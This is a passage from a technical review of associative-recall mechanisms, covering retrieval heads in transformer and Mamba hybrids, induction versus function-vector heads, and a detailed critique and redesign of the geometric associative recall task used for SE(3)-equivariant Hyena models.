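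| | 20 | 57.3% | 75.1% | 67.5% |
| | 60 | 36.2% | 39.6% | 66.5% |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 0 | 60.7% | 20.0% | 69.1% |
| | 20 | 59.0% | 18.6% | 68.6% |

Removing heads from Llama and Zamba2 largely hurt only tasks that require retrieval. Llamba, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, lost little. Bick and colleagues conclude that Llamba spreads retrieval over many weak heads. The MMLU scores fit that explanation, but Llamba started at only 20 percent on SWDE, so its score there could not fall far. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, removing 20 heads raised Llamba's perplexity by 71 percent, so some of these heads matter.

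Zamba2 has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues blocked nine selected attention heads in the model only at the final position, which prevents aggregation but leaves gathering intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70 percent. The Mamba-2 layers were left unchanged but could not take over the retrieval step without further training.

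Another version of Llamba, in which each layer was trained separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama, scored 33 percent on MMLU, compared with 67 percent for Llama. Replacing its layers with Llama's one at a time made little difference or did harm in most cases. However, restoring layer 17 raised the score to 50 percent, and restoring only that layer's two aggregate heads produced the same gain. Those two heads therefore closed half of the gap, but the remaining half contradicts the stronger claim that a few heads account for the whole difference.

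Bick and colleagues also disagree with the 2025 version of the study by Arora, Rathi and colleagues, which concluded that Mamba retrieves directly. Bick's group found gathering and aggregation in both kinds of model and suggested that shallow models trained on synthetic tasks may learn something different. The 2026 revision of the Arora and Rathi study found an association step inside Mamba's layer, which removed much of this conflict.

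### Building a model around the retrieval heads

If a synthetic task identifies the heads that matter for text, a model that keeps only those heads should keep most of its retrieval ability. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They ranked its 512 heads by ablation on the dictionary task, kept the top ones, replaced the others with recurrent heads, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original.

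| Attention heads kept | Dictionary task | SWDE | Retrieval-heavy tasks, relative to the original | Knowledge tests, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 49.2% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 88.3% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 101.3% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 95.8% | 101.9% |

The 95 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because the five retrieval-heavy tasks include the dictionary task used to select the heads. Without that task, keeping ten heads raises the relative score from about 66 to 93 percent, which is still a large gain. The choice of heads mattered more than their number. Hybrids that kept 96 heads in three evenly spaced layers scored between 82.1 and 95.5 percent, depending on which layers they kept. Bick and colleagues tested only models below 3 billion parameters, and they note that multi-step retrieval may rely on heads that the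 dictionary task doesn't identify.

### Generalized Associative Recall

Text often requires a model to combine retrieval with knowledge. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, built a benchmark for this called Generalized Associative Recall. In ordinary recall, the query is the same as the key and the answer is the same as the value. The benchmark replaces one or both of these identities with another relation. For example, a model given "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" should continue with "animal", which requires it to retrieve "dog" and know that a dog is an animal. Including versions that add negation or ask whether a statement is true, the benchmark has 384 tasks. GPT-4 averaged 71.5 percent at the time, which is little evidence about current models.

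Ni and colleagues studied Vicuna-33B, an open model with 60 layers of 52 heads, on eight tasks it solved well. To avoid running every activation swap, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from gradients. Induction heads were only one part of the circuit. In the example, they bring information about "dog" to the second "Mary", and other heads carry it to the end of the prompt, where "predicting heads" attend to "dog" and produce its category. For true-or-false questions, they found two heads that respond to true statements and two that respond to false ones.

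They then intervened on the attention patterns. A strong intervention forces a head to attend entirely to the correct token. A weak one gives it the pattern of whichever other head in the model is closest to attending correctly. Strong interventions on all the selected heads brought Vicuna-33B close to the much larger Llama-3-70B, and above it on negated tasks. Weak interventions helped less. Forcing the true and false heads into the correct state raised accuracy by 17, 14 and 6 percent in the 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna.

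These results show that later parts of the model can use the heads' output. They are weaker evidence that the heads normally limit performance, because both interventions require the researcher to know the correct token or answer in advance. Ni and colleagues also chose some steps of the circuit search by hand and left minor branches out of their diagrams.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

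Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find function-vector heads, they average a head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then insert this average into prompts with shuffled answers and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer.

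Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlapped in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks learned from ten examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

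Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. The tasks also differ from recall. If a prompt gives "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then asks about "wet", the model can't copy the answer "dry" because it is not in the input. The result is strong evidence against induction heads as a general explanation of learning from examples, but it doesn't show that models can work without them when the answer has to come from the input.

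Later ablations by Sabry and Belz appear to support the opposite conclusion, since removing induction heads lowered accuracy on simple tasks learned from examples. However, they removed the top induction heads in each layer, and some of those heads may also have high function-vector scores. Their result therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

The way the two kinds of heads develop during training suggests a link between them. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still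 develop.

### How well small synthetic tests predict performance at scale

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on six synthetic tasks with the perplexity of language models trained on text. Three of the tasks were versions of recall, and the others tested selective copying, compression and memorisation. The models trained on these tasks had only two blocks. The more than 500 language models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

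Among successive versions of Hyena, those with higher average synthetic scores had lower perplexity at every training budget. A check on Mamba showed the same pattern, but it compared only two designs. The relationship was noisier across architecture families, and memorisation scores varied too little to predict anything. The synthetic tests were therefore most reliable for judging changes to a single design.

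In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested predictions drawn from synthetic tasks and models below 100 million parameters. The tests used 64 larger training runs, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. One prediction was that Canon layers, which are short convolutions at several points in each layer, would improve transformers. Another was that with these layers, simple gated linear attention would match Gated DeltaNet. Both held at the larger scale. Most of these differences had been too small to see in ordinary training runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

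Low perplexity or a high average on standard benchmarks is poor evidence that a model retrieves well. Allen-Zhu's recurrent models matched or beat transformers in average score across 13 benchmarks. But every recurrent model scored below the transformers of the same size when it had to find a birth year among a few statements interleaved with 500 unrelated tokens.

A good synthetic score doesn't guarantee good recall in text either. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, DeltaNet was among the best recurrent models on MQAR, and the versions with learned forgetting learned the task more slowly. But Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which have learned forgetting, did better than DeltaNet on recall tokens in text. A caution from *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) applies here too. With a fixed training budget, synthetic scores measure how quickly an architecture acquires a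 skill, and a different kind of training data can change which architecture learns fastest.

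## Rebuilding the task for vectors in three dimensions

The recall tasks described so far use symbols, and two symbols are either the same or different. The positions of a molecule's atoms and the forces on them are vectors, whose coordinates change when the molecule rotates. In *SE(3)-Hyena Operator for Scalable Equivariant Learning* (2024), Moskalev, Prakash and colleagues adapted associative recall to this kind of data. The task keys, task values and query are three-dimensional vectors, and the answer must rotate with the input. The same team, at Johnson & Johnson, used the task again in *Geometric Hyena Network for Large-scale Equivariant Learning* (2025), calling it geometric associative recall.

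### Rotation, invariance and equivariance

A rotation in three dimensions is a 3×3 matrix R with RᵀR = I and determinant 1. The first condition preserves lengths and angles, because (Ru)ᵀ(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv. The second rules out reflections. For example, a quarter turn about the third axis sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). This is its effect on a short recall sequence with two pairs:

| | Original | After the quarter turn |
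|---|---|---|
| First key | (1, 2, 2) | (−2, 1, 2) |
| First value | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Second key | (0, 3, 2) | (−3, 0, 2) |
| Second value | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Query | (1, 2, 2) | (−2, 1, 2) |
| Correct answer | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Length of the query | 3 | 3 |
| Dot product of the query and the second key | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows, length and dot product, don't change under rotation, so they are invariant. The correct answer rotates with the input, so the function that returns it is equivariant. In *Scalars are universal*, Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2021) write invariance as f(Rx) = f(x) and equivariance as f(Rx) = R·f(x), for every input x and every rotation R.

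Ordinary networks have neither property by default. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating (1, 1) by half a turn gives (−1, −1), which an equivariant operation would also leave unchanged, but ReLU turns it into (0, 0).

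Molecular models usually respect these symmetries because the choice of coordinate axes is arbitrary. Rotating an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy, so the predicted energy should be invariant. The forces on its atoms and its dipole moment rotate with the molecule, so their predictions should be equivariant. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that a network without the symmetry has to relearn the same physical pattern in many orientations. An equivariant network often needs fewer training examples, which matters when each one comes from a computationally intensive simulation. Its symmetry also holds exactly, even for inputs unlike the training data.

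Some current models are unconstrained, meaning that the symmetry is not built in. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a trend towards such models in generative tasks and gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested models that predict the energies and forces of atoms, and scored their rotational equivariance out of 1. Families with equivariance built in, such as MACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98. The unconstrained PET, ORB and AllScaip models, which have to learn the symmetry from data, scored near zero.

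### The generator

Moskalev and colleagues generate a sequence in four steps:

1. Make a pair vocabulary of V key-value pairs. Each key and value gets a random direction, with all directions equally likely, and a length drawn uniformly between 1 and V.
2. Draw pairs from this vocabulary repeatedly and write them one after another, each as a key vector followed by a value vector.
3. End the sequence with a query, which is a copy of one of the keys. Make sure that its pair occurs at least once.
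4. Score the model by the mean squared error between its output and the value that belongs to the query.

The model receives only the vectors and a code for each position. No symbol marks a vector as a key or a value.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair vocabulary | Fixed or random | Random |
| Number of pairs, V | 4 | 3 to 6 |
| Tokens per sequence | 32 to 256 | 128 to 1,024 |
| Sequences for training, validation and testing | 2,600, 200 and 200 | 2,600, 200 and 200 |
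| Passes through the training set | 300 | 400 |

In the fixed version, all training, validation and test sequences share one pair vocabulary, and Moskalev and colleagues rotate each training sequence at random. In the random version, the training vocabularies keep changing. The team says the fixed version tests whether a model can learn the vocabulary and recognise it in any orientation. They argue that a model can solve the random version only by learning to retrieve.

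### What symmetry implies for the answer

Suppose an equivariant network sees only the query q. Turn the input about the axis that runs through q. The query doesn't move, so the output can't change either. But equivariance requires the output to turn about the same axis, and the only vectors that such a turn leaves in place lie on the axis itself. The output must therefore be a multiple of q:

f(q) = c(‖q‖)·q,

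where the number c can depend only on the query's length. Adding position codes doesn't help, because they are plain numbers and contain no direction.

In the example, an equivariant network can use the query (1, 2, 2) alone to produce (2, 4, 4) or (−1, −2, −2), but not the correct answer, (2, 0, 0). The closest multiple of the query is (0.22, 0.44, 0.44), which leaves a squared error of 3.56, compared with the answer's squared length of 4. The network has to get the missing part of the answer from the rest of the sequence. This is true even with a fixed vocabulary and any amount of training, because an equivariant network can't store a direction in its weights.

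Villar and colleagues prove the general form. If a function of the vectors v(1), …, v(n) is equivariant under rotations and reflections, it can be written as

Σ f(t)·v(t),

where each coefficient f(t) depends only on the dot products between the inputs. Perfect recall has this form, with a coefficient of 1 on one copy of the right value and 0 on everything else. A network that is equivariant under rotations alone may also use cross products. The cross product a×b is perpendicular to both a and b, and it turns with them.

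But context is not the same as retrieval. With a fixed vocabulary, a network can memorise the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, just as one can know the shape of a constellation without knowing which way it is facing tonight. Two vectors that it recognises are enough to work out the orientation. Let k be the first key in the example and w the second value, (0, 0, 1). Then the first value is

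0.4·k − 0.8·w + 0.8·(k×w).

This correctly gives (2, 0, 0) for the original sequence and (0, 2, 0) after the quarter turn. The three coefficients are ordinary numbers that training can store in the weights. The network can recognise k and w by their lengths, 3 and 1, and the first value does not need to appear in the input.

A low error on the fixed version therefore shows that a model has learned a shape and can place it in any orientation. This is useful for molecules, whose parts often have standard shapes, but it may not involve association or retrieval. The random version removes this solution because the coefficients would differ for every vocabulary, so only the random version can test recall in the same sense as the token tasks.

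The task also has symmetries other than rotation. If the same one-to-one transformation is applied to every vector in the sequence, including the query, the correct answer changes in the same way. This holds for stretching, shifting and reflecting the input, and for swapping one set of symbols for another in the token task. Rotational equivariance restricts the network but does not help it match each value to its key.

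### Floors in squared error

A score on this task needs floors to compare it with, as on the token tasks. Neither paper gives them, but they follow from the sampling rule. A model that always outputs the zero vector has a squared error equal to the squared length of the correct value. For lengths drawn uniformly between 1 and V, the average is

(1/(V−1)) ∫ r² dr = (V³ − 1)/(3(V − 1)) = (V² + V + 1)/3,

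with the integral running from 1 to V. Zero is also the mean of the answers over the whole data set, because opposite directions are equally likely. Moskalev and colleagues report that their non-equivariant models learned only the data set's mean, which would put them at this floor.

A better strategy without binding is to output the mean of the V values in the vocabulary. Because the values are independent and point in random directions, this multiplies the expected error by 1 − 1/V. The strategy is equivariant, and a network can carry it out by averaging every second vector in the sequence, without comparing any key with the query.

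| V | Always zero | Mean of the values | One of the values at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.33 | 2.89 | 5.78 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 5.25 | 10.50 |
| 5 | 10.33 | 8.27 | 16.53 |
| 6 | 14.33 | 11.94 | 23.89 |

These figures add up the squared errors of the three coordinates. Software often averages over the coordinates instead, which divides every figure by three.

Raw errors at different V are not comparable. An error of 4 at V = 3 is larger than the error from outputting the mean of the values, while at V = 6 it is only 28 percent of the error from outputting zero. Moskalev and colleagues found that all models got worse as the vocabulary grew, which they attribute to the larger number of possible associations and the less frequent repetition of each pair. Part of the increase must come from the scale, since the error from outputting zero more than triples between V = 3 and V = 6.

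Squared error also penalises guessing, which accuracy on a token task doesn't. A model that picks one of four values at random is right a quarter of the time, yet its error is 1.5 times that of outputting zero. If a model returned the right value with probability p and a wrong one otherwise, it would need p above 0.625 to beat the mean of the values at V = 4. A model that blends the values does better. With weight p on the right value and the rest spread evenly over the others, its expected error is

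(1 − p)²·V/(V − 1)

times the zero floor. At V = 4, a weight of 0.5 gives an error of 2.33 and a weight of 0.9 gives 0.09. An intermediate error therefore has at least two readings: the model may blend the values on every sequence, or it may retrieve perfectly on some sequences and fail on others.

The fixed version has different floors. Its zero floor is the mean squared length of the values in one vocabulary. At V = 4 this is 7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 between draws. A model can also memorise the best multiple of the query for each key. Averaged over random directions, this removes a third of the error and leaves 4.67, which is below the mean-of-values floor of 5.25 even though the model uses only the query from the sequence.

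### Few pairs, repeated many times

A sequence of 256 tokens contains about 128 pairs. With V = 4, each distinct pair appears about 32 times, or about 128 times in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. At any length, the model has only four associations to store, which amount to 24 numbers including keys and values. The token generator specified earlier produces 32 different pairs, once each.

Moskalev and colleagues observed in 2024 that their model generalised better on longer sequences, and suggested that this was because the queried pair occurs more often in them.

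The repetition also undermines the task as a test of long-range memory. If the generator draws the four pairs independently and with equal probability, the queried pair is among the last ten with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. A model that could see only the last 21 tokens, including the query, would therefore have the answer in view that often, whether the sequence had 256 tokens or 1,024. At V = 6 the figure is 84 percent. A good score on long sequences shows that a model can handle the length without becoming unstable or losing the signal among other tokens, but not that it can carry an association across hundreds of tokens.

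### Lengths as labels

A random length works as a label for its key because every copy of the key has exactly the same length, rotation doesn't change it, and two different keys almost never share one. The average gap between the two closest lengths among V keys is 1/(V + 1), or 0.2 at V = 4. With no noise in the data, a network can match the query to its key by length alone. It then treats the keys as symbols, and the only geometric part of the task is copying the value vector.

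Different key lengths can also cause an attention head that scores keys by dot product to give the wrong key the highest score. In the example, the query's dot product is 9 with its own key but 10 with the second key, because the second key is longer and points in a similar direction. For random vocabularies with V = 4, some other key has a larger dot product than the right one in about 21 percent of queries. If a layer first scales the keys to the same length, the right key always has the largest dot product. Random lengths therefore make the task easier for one kind of matching and harder for another, and either effect could cause a difference between two models.

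A second problem is that the papers' descriptions of how a key relates to its value may conflict. Both papers state that a rotation matrix links the two vectors of a pair, which requires the vectors to have equal length because rotation preserves length. But the papers also describe a pair as two vectors with randomly sampled directions and magnitudes. If the generator draws the two magnitudes separately, they will almost never be equal, and no rotation can turn a key into a value of a different length.

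The published material doesn't show which reading is right. The code printed in the papers covers the vector convolution and, in the 2024 paper, the attention layer, but not the data generator. Moskalev and colleagues' posters for *SE(3)-Hyena Operator for Scalable Equivariant Learning* and *Geometric Hyena Networks for Large-scale Equivariant Learning* label each pair with its own rotation, from R1 to Rn. Rotation preserves length, so the labels are consistent with one length per pair, though the diagrams may omit a change of scale.

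If each pair has its own length, shared by its key and value, the query's length is enough to identify the value. For example, the key (1, 2, 2) and the value (2, 1, −2) both have length 3. A network could average all the earlier vectors of length 3 to get (1.5, 1.5, 0), then double the result and subtract the query. This gives the right answer, (2, 1, −2), without using the fact that the two vectors were neighbours. The network could therefore skip the association step, which is the hard part of the token task for many models. If keys and values have separate lengths, this shortcut disappears, and a model has to use the order of the vectors to find out which value goes with which key.

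Linking each key to its value by a rotation also adds no rule for a model to learn. Infinitely many rotations turn any vector into any other of equal length, so the link only requires the key and value to have the same length. A single rotation shared by all pairs would be a rule, but a fixed rotation R would break the task's rotational symmetry, because rotating the whole sequence by Q changes the matrix that links key to value to QRQᵀ, which generally differs from R.

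### An improved specification

The following version keeps the idea of geometric associative recall and removes the shortcuts. It has 32 pairs in 256 tokens.

1. For each sequence, draw 32 keys and 32 values as vectors of length 1 in random directions. Redraw any vector that lies within 15 degrees of an earlier one. Length now contains no information, and a rotation can turn any key into its value.
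2. Write each pair once, with the value directly after the key. Start the table at a random position from 1 to 192, so that the distance to the query varies, and fill the remaining positions before the query with zero vectors.
3. Put the query, a copy of one key, at position 256. Read the model's answer at that position. Moskalev and colleagues instead pool the vectors from all positions into one output, which makes it harder to locate the retrieval step by swapping activations.
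4. Train on new sequences throughout and test on 3,000 others, with the squared error summed over the three coordinates.
5. Report the normalised error, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared length of the correct answers. Outputting zero scores exactly 1, and outputting the mean of the table's values scores slightly less.
6. Report accuracy as well, counting an answer as correct if the right value is the closest of the 32 values in the table. The floor is again 1/32. Together with the normalised error, this helps to distinguish a model that blends values from one that retrieves only some of the time.
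7. Run the same rebinding control as on the token task. Here a model that retrieves should have a normalised error near zero against the new values and about 2 against the old ones. A model that ignores the pairing has the same average error against both.
8. For models without built-in symmetry, turn each test sequence at random and compare the output with the turned version of the original output.

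The rebinding control is also useful on a fixed vocabulary, because a model that has memorised the vocabulary's shape would keep giving the old value, while a model that retrieves would switch to the new one.

Adding pairs crowds the directions in three dimensions, a problem that symbols don't have. Among 32 keys in independent random directions, the one nearest to a given key is typically about 20 degrees away. With the minimum angle of 15 degrees, the query's dot product is 1 with the right key and at most 0.966 with any other vector. Because this gap can be as small as 0.034, softmax attention on the raw vectors needs a large multiplier to separate them. A model might therefore fail at 32 pairs because it can't separate similar directions, even if it has enough memory for the pairs.

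Two variants help to separate these causes:

- Vary V from 4 to 32 while keeping the sequence at 256 tokens and writing each pair only once. Repeat this with a minimum angle of 5 degrees and then 15. If the error depends on the angle much more than on V, the model's limit is in telling directions apart.
- Give each key an invariant label, such as a random symbol, and repeat the label at the query. The model can then match symbols, as in the token task, and only the values are geometric. If a model solves this version but fails when it has to match directions, it can store and copy vectors, and the difficulty lies in comparing the keys.

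## What equivariant models do on the geometric task

Moskalev and colleagues tested two models of their own, SE(3)-Hyena (2024) and Geometric Hyena (2025), on geometric associative recall. Both are long-convolution models whose output rotates with the input. SE(3) refers to the rotations and shifts of three-dimensional space. Both models learned the random version of the task, but the researchers measured only the output error and did not examine how the trained models retrieve the answer.

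### A Hyena layer for vectors

Each layer has a vector stream of three-dimensional vectors, which rotate with the input, and a scalar stream of numbers, which don't change when the input rotates. In the recall task, the vector stream starts with the task keys, task values and query, and the scalar stream starts with 16 numbers that encode each token's position.

A layer processes both streams in four steps:

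1. A projection computes a q, a k and a v for each token, in scalar and vector form. These correspond to attention queries, keys and values.
2. A long convolution combines the q's and k's of the whole sequence.
3. A gate multiplies the result at each position by a number between 0 and 1.
4. The layer multiplies the gated result by that position's v, element by element for scalars and with a cross product for vectors.

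In the convolutions described earlier, training fixes the filter. Here the k's serve as the filter, so it changes with the input. For vectors, the convolution is

u(i) = Σ q(j) × k(i−j),

where the sum runs over all positions j, and positions wrap around at the ends of the sequence. If two vectors turn, their cross product turns with them. For example, (1, 2, 2) × (0, 0, 1) is (2, −1, 0). After a quarter turn about the third axis, the cross product is (1, 2, 0), which is (2, −1, 0) after the same turn. The sum turns too, so the convolution is equivariant.

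Computing it directly would take N² cross products for N tokens. But each coordinate of a cross product is the difference of two ordinary products. The first coordinate of u, for instance, is

q₂ ∗ k₃ − q₃ ∗ k₂,

where the subscripts pick out coordinates and ∗ is an ordinary convolution of two lists of numbers. The three coordinates take six of these convolutions, and the fast Fourier transform computes each one in about N·log N steps.

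Geometric Hyena also lets the scalar and vector streams interact inside the convolution. Multiplying a scalar by a vector gives a new vector, and the dot product of two vectors gives a new scalar. *Clebsch-Gordan Transformer* (2025) shows that the cross-product convolution is a special case of a method that also handles more complex geometric features.

The cross product in step 4 makes the layer more like attention than it first appears, because

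(q × k) × v = (q·v)·k − (k·v)·q.

The layer's output is therefore a sum of vectors from across the sequence, each weighted by a dot product with the current position's v. The convolution pairs position j with position i−j, where i is the current position. At position 256, a match at position 10 returns the vector from position 246, but recall requires the one from position 11. A single convolution can't correct this for every pair at once, so the model needs another way to join neighbouring positions.

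### Which models learned to recall

In 2024, Moskalev and colleagues compared SE(3)-Hyena with an equivariant attention model of nearly the same size and with ordinary versions of Hyena and the transformer. In 2025, they used longer sequences and added two published equivariant attention models, Vector Neuron Transformer and Equiformer. They also built G-Transformer, which matches Geometric Hyena except that it uses dot-product attention instead of the long convolution.

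| Study | Model | Random version of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SE(3)-Hyena | Learned to retrieve |
| 2024 | Equivariant attention | Slightly better than the non-equivariant models |
| 2024 | Ordinary Hyena and transformer | Learned only the mean |
| 2025 | Geometric Hyena | Learned to retrieve |
| 2025 | G-Transformer | Learned to retrieve |
| 2025 | Vector Neuron Transformer, Equiformer | Struggled, but beat the non-equivariant models |
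| 2025 | Ordinary Hyena and transformer | Learned only the mean |

These are the papers' own descriptions. The papers show the errors only in plots, without the error floors derived earlier, so it is hard to tell how close the successful models came to perfect recall.

On the fixed version, where the vocabulary stays the same, the 2024 attention model matched SE(3)-Hyena at every length. It could hardly retrieve from a vocabulary that changed. Together, these results support the earlier argument that a model can solve the fixed version by memorising the vocabulary's shape.

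Geometric Hyena had lower error than G-Transformer with vocabularies of three, five and six pairs, and about the same error with four. It also learned the task at small widths, where G-Transformer did poorly. All the 2025 models started from a learning rate of 0.001, so part of the difference may come from tuning. Equiformer ran out of memory above 256 tokens.

Moskalev and colleagues also tested the 2025 models on molecules. The table gives errors on backbone-only versions of the molecules. The protein task was to predict how far each atom moves.

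| Model | RNA stability (Open Vaccine) | RNA reactivity (Ribonanza-2k) | Protein motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Hyena | 0.363 | 0.529 | 1.80 |
| G-Transformer | 0.412 | 0.537 | 2.45 |
| Vector Neuron Transformer | 0.401 | 0.659 | – |
| Equiformer | 0.409 | 0.649 | Out of memory |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.400 | 0.637 | 75.83 |
| Ordinary Hyena | 0.447 | 0.810 | 48.94 |

Recall scores only partly predicted these results. The two models that learned to retrieve were also the best on RNA reactivity. But on RNA stability, G-Transformer did no better than the ordinary transformer, which had learned only to predict the mean on the recall task. On protein motion, G-Transformer did worse than a simple linear baseline, which had an error of 2.27. The protein test excluded Vector Neuron Transformer because its public code can't output vectors. Recall also requires a vector output, so the model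 must have been adapted for that task, which makes its weak recall score harder to interpret.

With its long convolution, Geometric Hyena ran at least 20 times faster than the equivariant attention models at 30,000 tokens, and it could process up to 2.7 million tokens on one GPU. The recall test stopped at 1,024 tokens, so it provides little evidence about recall at these lengths.

### Where the association step may come from

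The projection changed between the two studies. In SE(3)-Hyena it works on each token separately. In Geometric Hyena and G-Transformer, it also takes in the token before and the token after:

x̂(i) = x(i) + ½·[a·(x(i) − x(i−1)) + b·(x(i) − x(i+1))].

A small network computes the numbers a and b from the distances between the vectors and from the scalar stream, which contains the position codes.

This layer can perform the association step by itself. Suppose the task key (1, 2, 2) comes just before the task value (2, 0, 0). With a = −2 and b = 0, the projection at the value's position gives

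(2, 0, 0) − (1, −2, −2) = (1, 2, 2),

which is the key. The layer has a separate projection for q, k and v, so it can use the preceding vector as the attention key and leave the attention value as (2, 0, 0). A single layer of attention can then match the query to the key and return the value, as in the induction circuit.

For tokens, a short convolution has the same function, and one-layer attention needed it to learn recall. The neighbour-aware projection may explain why equivariant attention nearly failed in 2024 but succeeded in 2025:

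| | Projection of each token alone (2024) | Projection with neighbours (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Long convolution | Learned to retrieve | Learned to retrieve |
| Attention | Nearly failed | Learned to retrieve |

If so, the attention model may have done worse in the 2024 study only because it lacked a way to join each key to its value, and the result doesn't show that long convolution is better than attention at retrieval. Both studies tested a vocabulary of four pairs, and at that size Geometric Hyena and G-Transformer did about equally well once both had the new layer.

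However, the attention mechanism changed too. The 2024 model scored a pair of tokens by the length of the cross product of their q and k, then weighted that cross product by the resulting attention. By the symmetry argument given earlier, a projection that works on one vector at a time can only stretch or shrink it. The query and its matching key are identical vectors, so in the first layer their q and k are parallel and the cross product is zero. The matching key therefore gets the lowest possible score and contributes nothing to the output. Later layers work with mixtures of vectors and may avoid this problem. G-Transformer uses dot products, which suit exact matching better. Moskalev and colleagues report that in early experiments the dot-product version did as well as the cross-product version or better, so this change may not explain the whole improvement.

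The 2025 design also scales the keys and values to length 1, so longer keys no longer have an advantage in attention. Its projection takes in weighted averages of the whole sequence, so it isn't purely local. Testing all four combinations in the table within one study, with everything else fixed, would separate the effect of the projection from that of the long convolution.

SE(3)-Hyena managed without neighbour information in its projection, so the new layer isn't necessary for a long-convolution model. One possible solution uses the lengths of the vectors as labels:

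- In the scalar stream, the projection uses the position codes to set k to 1 at position 1 and to 0 elsewhere, and sets q to each token's length. The convolution then gives u(i) = q(i−1), so every position receives the length of the vector before it.
- Another layer sends the query's length to every position.
- Wherever the two lengths agree, the model passes on the vector. Averaging over positions then gives the right value, apart from a scale factor that depends on how often the pair occurs.

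This would be real retrieval, but the model would match numbers instead of directions. If a key and its value have the same length, as one reading of the task suggests, the model would not even need the shift. No experiment has tested whether SE(3)-Hyena works this way.

Moskalev and colleagues suggest that Geometric Hyena succeeds through a similar two-step process, first associating keys and values locally and then comparing the results across the sequence. This is plausible given the design, but they didn't test it inside the model. When they removed the local part of the projection in a model trained on RNA, the error on all-atom Open Vaccine molecules rose from 0.339 to 0.450. This shows that local context matters for RNA, but it doesn't show that local context joins keys to values in recall.

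### A vector-recall model that researchers have opened

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a model that recalls vectors. The model is an ordinary transformer without built-in symmetry, and its task combines recall with prediction.

Each sequence contains segments from several systems. Each system has a random 5×5 orthogonal matrix U, which rotates or reflects a five-dimensional vector, and multiplying a state by U gives the next state. Each segment opens with a label, and the system a label refers to changes from one sequence to the next. In "( a₁ a₂ a₃ ) { b₁ b₂ b₃ } (", the last label marks a return to the first system, so the correct continuation is a₄. The model uses the label as a key to find the right system, but it has to apply that system's matrix to a₃ because a₄ hasn't appeared earlier for it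 to copy.

After a₄, the model can identify which system to continue without the label, because only one of the two systems turns its last state into a₄. The transformer, with 12 layers and 2.4 million parameters, learned to predict these later states before the first one. Its error on the first state stayed high, then fell sharply after about 15 million training sequences with one earlier system and 25 million with five.

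Daniels and colleagues then changed the test sequences:

- With a label that belonged to a different earlier system, the model predicted the first state badly, but its later predictions hardly changed.
- They arranged the systems so that all of them reached the same state at the point of recall. Only the label could then reveal which one would continue. The first prediction remained good, but with two systems the error on the second rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, roughly the error from always answering zero.
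- With a label that hadn't appeared before, later predictions also got worse towards the end of training. The model therefore doesn't ignore the label completely after the first state.

They looked for the corresponding circuits using edge pruning, which learns which connections between components a model can lose while still performing a task. The full model had 32,936 connections. Pruning left 200 for the first state and 40 for the second, and the two sets had no connections in common.

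| Connections kept | Error on the first state | Error on the second state |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200, chosen for the first state | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40, chosen for the second state | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The lack of overlap is limited evidence for two mechanisms, because Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can compute the same thing. The pruning also used a single arrangement of five systems and a model from an earlier training run, and each circuit had about five times the full model's error on its own task. The 40 connections still predicted the first state much better than always predicting zero would, so the separation isn't complete. Changing the labels gives stronger evidence for two mechanisms, because it affected the two predictions differently and this test doesn't require choosing a circuit.

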